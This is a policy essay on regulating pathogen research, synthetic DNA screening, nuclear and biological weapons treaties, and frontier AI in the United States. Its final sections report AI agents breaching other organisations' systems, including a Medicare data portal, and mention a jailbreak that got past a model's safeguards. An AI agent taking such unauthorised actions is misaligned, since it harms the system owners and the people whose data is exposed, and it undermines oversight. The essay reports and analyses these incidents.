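According to the policy, Congress would have to act to stop all such research. The policy leaves private work to a group of agencies that will explore new rules or legislation. Licensing is the obvious alternative, and it is workable. Since 2015 Canada has required a licence for almost all laboratory work with human pathogens above the lowest risk group, regardless of who pays, and licence holders must report accidents to the national health agency. Canadian officials can therefore compare the number of accidents with the number of licensed laboratories, which American regulators lack the data to do.

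## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Rules on pathogen research apply to laboratories, but governments can also act earlier, through the companies that sell made-to-order DNA. Many of these companies already check their orders voluntarily, and a US policy of November 2026 will make checks compulsory for those that supply federally funded researchers. No American law yet requires checks for all customers.

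### How screening works

A researcher who needs a particular piece of DNA, for example to develop a vaccine or a diagnostic test, can order it by entering its sequence on a supplier's website. The supplier builds the molecule from chemicals and ships it. Suppliers sell RNA, a related molecule, in the same way, and official documents call both synthetic nucleic acids. Some laboratories make their own DNA with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser.

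*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* explains that synthetic DNA, unlike most laboratory supplies, could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen without first having a sample of it. Suppliers try to prevent this by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. If the sequence matches, a specialist has to review the order. Suppliers do not usually refuse these orders, because people who develop vaccines and tests often need DNA from dangerous pathogens.

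Tests have found gaps in screening software. Developers have since patched or upgraded their tools, and *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that the newer versions perform better.

### What it costs to check an order

Anyone can design a sequence on a computer, and AI tools are making that easier, but the design can't infect anybody until someone turns it into a molecule. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) describes this synthesis step as a critical point of control. The market is fairly concentrated. Members of one trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), have most of the world's capacity, so it is much easier to supervise the suppliers than to supervise every laboratory that buys from them.

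Published estimates of the cost of screening range from about $1 to $15 per order, but they do not all cover the same work. The lower figure, £0.95, covers only the customer check on a gene-length order. The higher figure comes from suppliers quoted in *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, who said they needed someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics to interpret sequence matches.

Most of the difference probably depends on how many orders the software flags and how long each review takes. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* estimates that about 5% of orders are flagged and that each takes several hours to review. If a review takes four hours at $75 an hour, it costs $300, or $15 averaged across all orders. RAND Europe expects suppliers to flag 0.5% to 4% of orders under new rules and assumes each review costs €100, which averages €0.50 to €4 per order. It adds that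 some companies now pay only $20 to check a customer.

Suppliers disagree about the burden of screening. In the interviews reported in *Screening State of Play*, three companies with their own databases did not find it too costly. The other established IGSC members noticed the cost, and a few said it was mainly staff time spent on flagged orders. Many thought the cost reasonable compared with the consequences of producing a dangerous sequence, and seven suppliers passed at least some of it on to customers.

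Screening is a heavier burden for small companies, which have fewer orders over which to spread the cost of experts and software. It also takes up a growing share of the price of DNA, which keeps getting cheaper while the cost of screening has stayed flat. A company that screens can lose business to one that doesn't, especially among customers who want fast delivery. Since the company bears the cost and everyone else gets most of the benefit, an unregulated market will probably produce too little screening.

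### Weighing the cost against the risk

RAND Europe compared three policies for the European Union over ten years. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on DNA screening, paid for part of the study. The benefit of each policy depends on four numbers:

Expected benefit = yearly chance of a disaster × chance that it starts with a DNA order in the EU × chance that the policy stops it × harm

| Policy | Average yearly cost | Average yearly benefit | Attacks stopped |
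|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | €180 million | 1% |
| Condition on EU research grants | €140 million | €920 million | 6% |
| Legal requirement for everyone | €660 million | €4.1 billion | 35% |

Going from the funding condition to a legal requirement would cost another €520 million a year and bring another €3.2 billion in benefits, so even the strictest step passes the marginal test. (The study's summary gives the net benefit of a legal requirement as €4.6 billion a year, but that is the estimate for 2036. The ten-year average is €3.5 billion.)

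Almost half the cost of the legal requirement is the value of research that scientists would delay, change, abandon or move abroad. The added cost of ordering DNA matters less, because synthetic DNA usually makes up under 1% of a research budget. RAND Europe estimates that screening would add about a fifth to the total cost of ordering it, which would raise the cost of research by at most 0.2%.

Most of the benefit comes from preventing pandemics. Relying on expert forecasts, the study assumes a 1% chance in 2027 of a pandemic about as harmful as COVID-19, which would cost the EU €12–28 trillion. At the midpoint, €20 trillion, the expected loss is €200 billion a year. A legal requirement would cost €420 million in 2027, so it would pay for itself by preventing about 0.2% of that loss.

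The forecasts are the weak part of this calculation, since nobody can check them against a record of past attacks. The researchers ran their model 1,000 times with different values for more than 200 uncertain inputs, and about 7% of the runs, mostly those with a low pandemic risk, showed a net loss. The study also leaves out some of the longer-term effects on innovation.

### From voluntary codes to a funding condition

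Suppliers founded the IGSC in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard in 2024. Suppliers are not required to follow any of these, and outsiders have had no agreed way to check whether a company that claims to screen does it well.

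The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) made federal life sciences funding conditional on researchers buying from suppliers that stated they met its screening standards. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

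The replacement policy took 18 months. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, and it takes effect in stages until October 2027. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's main duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers.
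- An approved supplier must put orders through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Researchers and institutions that break the rules face the same funding penalties as under the July 2026 policy on pathogen research.

The largest improvement is that NIST will test screening systems and suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, so universities will not have to judge suppliers themselves. The testing depends on money that NIST may not get. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the change but pointed out that NIST has a lot to do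 in a short time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*.

The executive order had also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, but the new policy only encourages this. The pathogen policy has the same gap. A later president could revise the new policy without asking Congress.

### The bills in Congress and the EU proposal

Only legislation can cover every supplier. In January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. The bill would apply to every supplier that sells to American customers and would include audits and tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Civil penalties could reach $500,000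 for individuals and $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*.

The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next session, which begins in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse then, so supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. It would require suppliers to screen for certain high-risk products and report on them, and would also cover benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*.

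| Measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| IGSC protocol and international standard | Nobody by law |
| US framework of 2024 | Nobody now, because the 2026 policy replaced it |
| US policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences money, and indirectly their suppliers |
| Senate and House bills | Nobody unless Congress passes them |
| EU Biotech Act | Nobody until the Parliament and member states adopt it |

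### Privacy, foreign suppliers and benchtop machines

The DNA sequences a company orders can reveal what product it is developing. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that suppliers generally promise in their contracts not to share them, and that some consider this promise critical to their business. The supplier has to know the sequence to make it, so the supplier's own screening reveals little new. The loss of privacy comes from outside screening services, stored records and reports to the government.

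Under the 2026 policy, according to NTI, verified screening services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. RAND Europe expects suppliers to release 95 to 99% of flagged orders after review. If American services report every flagged order before that review, nearly all the reports will concern legitimate research. NIST has not yet standardised the procedure, and it could prevent many of these reports by having the services wait for the supplier's review unless the danger is urgent.

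Foreign suppliers are a more serious problem for the policy's effectiveness. In RAND Europe's model, even an EU-wide legal requirement fails to stop about 65% of attacks, mostly because people order from abroad. The estimated benefits still exceed the costs after allowing for this. A rule in a large market can also lead foreign companies to screen, since a supplier that wants American customers may find it easier to screen everybody than to run two systems. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the US market to spread screening in this way. RAND Europe calculates that such effects could raise the benefits of an EU law by about half, but warns that companies might instead move to countries without rules.

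Benchtop machines let a laboratory make its own DNA, so no supplier checks the order. The new American policy requires these machines to run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that this applies only to new machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange old ones, but they don't have to. The gap should shrink as laboratories replace their equipment, which could take years.

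Gronvall also points out that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a pandemic whatever its cause.

Large suppliers' support for a mandate is another reason for care. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for one, together with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Companies that already screen would gain if their competitors had to pay for it too. They may still be right, since it is unfair that careful companies lose business to careless ones. But if these companies also wrote the standards, they could make compliance needlessly expensive for small rivals, and Hopkins lists such regulatory capture among the main risks.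 Free, government-tested screening software would reduce both problems.

### Is this under-regulation?

On present evidence, regulation of synthetic DNA orders is inadequate, more clearly so than in most other areas. The European Union has no legal requirement in force, and the American policy covers only customers with federal funding, which leaves out those who most need checking. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding. They mostly work at institutions that already have safety committees. Somebody planning an attack has no federal grant to lose and can look for a supplier that serves only private customers.

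Extending the policy to everyone should also be cheap, because suppliers to federally funded researchers will already have the necessary systems. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes that these suppliers will choose to screen all their customers. If nearly all do, a law would prevent less additional harm but also cost less.

RAND Europe calculated how far its assumptions would have to be wrong for an EU-wide requirement to cost more than it was worth in 2036. Any one of the following would be enough:

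- The chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 is below 0.06% a year, where the study assumes at least 1%.
- The disasters that screening stops would cost the EU less than €1 trillion each.
- Fewer than 20% of those covered comply.
- More than 11% of research stops or moves abroad, where the study expects 0.6%.

Each of these thresholds comes from changing one assumption while holding the others fixed, which makes the result look more robust than it is. If the chance of a pandemic and its cost were each five times lower than the study assumes, the expected loss would be 25 times lower. The requirement would then probably fail the test, even though neither figure had crossed its own threshold.

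Regulators will be able to check the burden of screening fairly soon, once the American policy is fully in force and suppliers have records of how many orders they flag, how long reviews take and how many legitimate customers they turn away. RAND Europe expects suppliers to wrongly refuse 0.01 to 0.11% of legitimate orders. If they delayed or refused several per cent, Congress would have a good reason to fix the screening systems before extending the requirement to everyone.

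## Treaties on nuclear material and biological weapons

Screening DNA orders can hinder a terrorist, but a government that wants a biological weapon can make the DNA without ordering it. Two treaties are meant to restrain governments. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, relies on professional inspectors, while the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has none.

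### What nuclear inspectors do

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire them and must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

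1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant.
2. Plant operators keep accounts of their material, and the government reports every change.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find by counting, weighing and sampling.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras reveal whether anybody has moved material. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".
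5. If the IAEA cannot rule out a diversion, its board of 35 countries can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a country could make one bomb. It also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion of that amount. The time allowed is shorter for material that needs less work to turn into a weapon.

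| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. It has roughly 280 inspectors and spends around €160 million a year on safeguards from its regular budget. The world's reactors generate about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, so that spending comes to about €0.06 per megawatt-hour, a negligible part of the price of electricity. Plant operators and governments have costs of their own, but the system does not seem extravagant.

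### Accounting for plutonium

At an ordinary power station, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. Accounting is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Inspectors there have to rely on measurements of liquids and powders:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a small plant starts the year with 20 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 95 kg. It should have 25 kg left, but inspectors measure 24.4 kg, so 0.6 kg is unaccounted for. At this kind of plant, the IAEA expects a typical measurement error of about 1% of the material processed, or 1 kg here. The missing 0.6 kg is within that error, but a loss of 8 kg, which the IAEA calls a significant quantity, would be obvious.

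A plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, would have a typical error of 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the missing amount must be about 3.3 times the typical error, or 264 kg (33 significant quantities). Monthly accounts would lower the threshold to about 22 kg, but somebody who took a little each month could stay below it. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and continuous monitoring at such plants.

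In 2003 officials disclosed that over 25 years Japan's older plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected, about 3% of the total. They later attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay, but 59 kg remained unexplained. Nobody has found evidence of theft, but accounting alone could not rule it out.

### A secret programme that inspectors found

Accounting covers only material that a government declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared locations and take samples there. More than 140 countries have adopted it.

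Those powers worked in Iran. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took samples at three undeclared locations, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and the IAEA reported man-made uranium particles at all three. Uranium is hard to clean up completely, so a few particles can reveal work that ended long before. But the discovery came late. According to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, the IAEA and Western governments date Iran's organised weapons programme to before 2003. Inspectors also had help from Israel, which had publicly named Turquzabad in 2018.

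### Iran since 2021

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under a 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) told its board that it had permanently lost track of how many uranium-enrichment centrifuges Iran had made.

Inspectors could still measure the uranium itself until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, a campaign the United States later joined. According to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

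Inspectors have not seen the stock since, although the timeliness goal is one month. Murphy reported on 19 November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nuclear sites were attacked again in a second war, which started in February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

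Iran told the IAEA that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that anyone who blames Iran is confusing the victim with the aggressor. Iran reasonably fears that information about its sites could help an attacker. But the IAEA had offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns, and Iran has still not reported what happened to the uranium.

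The IAEA could account for Iran's uranium until the day of the attack. The bombing damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but it also ended the inspections. The IAEA cannot force a government to admit inspectors. In November 2025 its board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand Iran's full compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto action in the Security Council.

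### What the biological convention forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons designed to spread them. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention had 189 members in 2025. It leaves safety rules for pathogen research to each country.

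Negotiators left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention because the Soviet Union would not accept them on its territory. The United States and Britain had already given up biological weapons, which they thought had little military value, and preferred a ban without inspections to no ban. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

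The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the leak only in 1992.

### How the 2001 negotiations ended

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to check compliance. The draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, allow visits to them and accept investigations of suspected violations. According to estimates from the late 1990s, an organisation to run this would have cost about $30 million a year, for around 100 visits and investigations.

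The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would expose defence work and commercial secrets without catching cheats. The group needed consensus, so the negotiations stopped, although the group's mandate still formally exists.

The convention now has a support unit of four people, one of them in a post that expires in 2027. Its budget is just over $2.1 million a year, according to *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological Weapons Convention* (2022). The IAEA spends roughly 80 times as much on nuclear safeguards. The unit collects members' yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but it does not check them, and many countries do not send one.

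### Why germs are harder to track than uranium

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and concentrating it takes hundreds or thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a heavily shielded plant to process the fuel. Both materials are radioactive, and neither can multiply, so if a government diverts any, the remaining stock will be smaller than the records show.

A single bacterium that divides every half hour has about a trillion descendants after twenty hours. A laboratory could therefore lose a few cells from a vial, and a check of its stock would not detect the loss. Many dangerous germs also live in soil or animals, so finding one proves much less than finding enriched uranium. The tanks that grow bacteria for weapons can also make vaccines or enzymes, and staff can sterilise the tanks before inspectors arrive.

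### The current talks

In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including its provisions on compliance. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August's session, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft text formally or provisionally. That figure overstates the progress made, because no part is binding unless every country accepts the whole text. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification. Members also disagree about export controls. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some want easier access to biological technology, while others insist on their right to refuse sales.

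The final session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

Even full agreement among members would not bring inspections soon. The BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a seven-person support unit, new bodies for scientific advice and international assistance, and another working group to develop verification measures. That group would report to the review conference due in 2032, unless members called a special conference earlier. The Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference expects members to lose several years of work if the talks fail.

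### Neglect or infeasibility

Those who think verification is infeasible argue that a small weapons laboratory could stay hidden or look like any other laboratory. Inspecting declared sites would then mostly burden honest countries. Inspections could also do harm, because a government that passed them would look innocent and its neighbours might relax their defences.

Supporters of inspections can point to Iraq. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Confronted with this, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents for weapons. The inspectors had found the programme from these imports, without measuring any stocks of bacteria. But it took them four years, even with powers that no country would grant voluntarily.

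Sverdlovsk is better evidence for a modest system. When outside scientists were able to visit in 1992, they mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been along a narrow line downwind of the military plant. A right to investigate suspicious outbreaks quickly might have exposed the Soviet programme in 1979. The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows that inspectors can visit commercial factories without stopping production, although chemical weapons are easier to track because an army needs tonnes of them.

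An inspectorate like the one planned in the 1990s would cost about $60 million a year in today's money. If each death avoided is valued at $14.2 million, it would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people by about 1 in 5 million. This estimate excludes the cost to laboratories and companies, but even if the total cost were ten times higher, the reduction needed would be only about 1 in 500,000. Nobody can show that inspections would reduce the risk by either amount, but the reductions needed are small enough to make inspections worth trying.

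Germs cannot feasibly be tracked as closely as plutonium, even with more money. But governments made a political choice to give the convention no right to investigate and a staff of four for a worldwide ban. In those respects, the convention regulates too little.

### Agreements on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, legally binds the countries that ratify it. However, they need not apply it to national security, and they report on their own compliance. Other international agreements on AI, such as the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, are voluntary. None of these agreements provides for inspectors to check how companies or governments develop AI.

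## Frontier AI in the United States

No treaty provides for inspections of AI companies, so rules for the most capable models, known as frontier models, are left to national governments. The United States is home to most of the leading developers but has no federal law written for their models. Their own promises, a few state laws and the risk of White House intervention constrain these developers. In June 2026 a government order led one company to withdraw two models worldwide.

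### What the companies promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon did the same. Each framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and explains how the company will test for them. If a model has one of these abilities, the company promises to add safeguards before release, for example filters that block certain requests or stronger protection against theft.

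A company can also change its promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. Careful developers pay for precautions that their competitors can skip, as do DNA suppliers that screen their orders.

The newest promises come from an accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their AI tools from breaking into other systems. Trump compared the accord to a constitution, while Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's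 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

In December, the White House published the accord's first deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic should each have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

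### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Laws in California and New York make some of these promises enforceable. Early versions of both bills already required major developers to publish safety protocols, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York later amended its law to resemble California's more closely.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
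| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who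 report serious dangers.

California's law requires disclosure rather than a licence. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the company decides what the framework requires. The company can weaken it at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's full duties, and 0.002% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion a year. A company is more likely to comply because it fears bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses a broken promise against it, than because it fears the penalty.

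### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. When the proposal ran into trouble with Senate rules, a committee rewrote it so that states would have to comply to receive certain broadband money (Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

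A June 2026 draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have made large developers publish safety frameworks, as California does, but it would also have temporarily overridden many state laws. The law firm DLA Piper listed three state laws on frontier developers among those the draft could displace. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft's safety framework the best federal one proposed so far but thought the override would do more harm than the framework would do good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told ArcaMax that states had already done far more for child safety and consumer protection than the draft would.

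In July two of its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Obernolte (2026), in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). According to Policy Gradients, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but mostly left states free to regulate how people use AI. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so the state laws on frontier developers still stand.

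### The executive order of June 2026

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which sets out a procedure for examining such models.

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
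2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The procedure is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law journal, argues that the president could not have required licences by order without authority from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. The order concentrates on cyberattacks, so a model that could help with biological weapons but was poor at hacking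 might not be covered.

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but still had not published it in October. De Mooy (2026) called the framework secretive in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

### How Anthropic came to withdraw two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter barred all foreign nationals from accessing them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the restrictions as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

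According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

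Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have known more than they told the company. But if other models could do the same thing, withdrawing this one would have reduced the risk very little. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

Commerce lifted the restriction in a letter dated 30 June, telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government (MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026)). Access returned by 1 July. Bove called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

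The legal basis for the order was doubtful. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether that covers use of a chatbot. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might ask a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay responds that the rule on foreigners inside the country expressly excludes ordinary compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer. It also finds it odd that Commerce relied on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries to exclude foreigners of every nationality. A customer sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the requirement.

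### Is this licensing?

OpenAI was about to launch its GPT-5.6 models when Anthropic's models became unavailable. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the administration approved a wider launch in July. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, and makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that although no single step amounts to licensing, together they do, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

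The table compares each case with licensing in the strict sense, in which approval has to come first.

| Case | Did a rule forbid access without approval? | Were the criteria public? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 to 30 June | Yes, for foreign nationals | No |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June until its wider launch | No, but OpenAI waited for approval | No |
| Other models covered by the June order | No | No |

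Anthropic's two models therefore literally required a licence for 18 days, although the requirement began only after they were on sale. No federal law requires a licence to release new AI models in general, but a developer that releases one without permission risks a similar letter. Conner is right that this threat can influence a company as strongly as a licence requirement would. However, a nuclear company applying for a licence knows the standards, receives reasons and can challenge a refusal. AI developers lack these protections, and the public has no assurance that anyone will check a given model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement the worst version of a licensing system.

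The secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over whether to label the company a risk to its supply chain, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were responding to a real danger or retaliating. Conner, whose think tank often criticizes Trump, accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models, if a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

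### Evidence that the rules are too weak

The most direct evidence comes from AI agents, which use software and the internet to carry out tasks by themselves. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic has also reported that its agents broke into other companies' systems.

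In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

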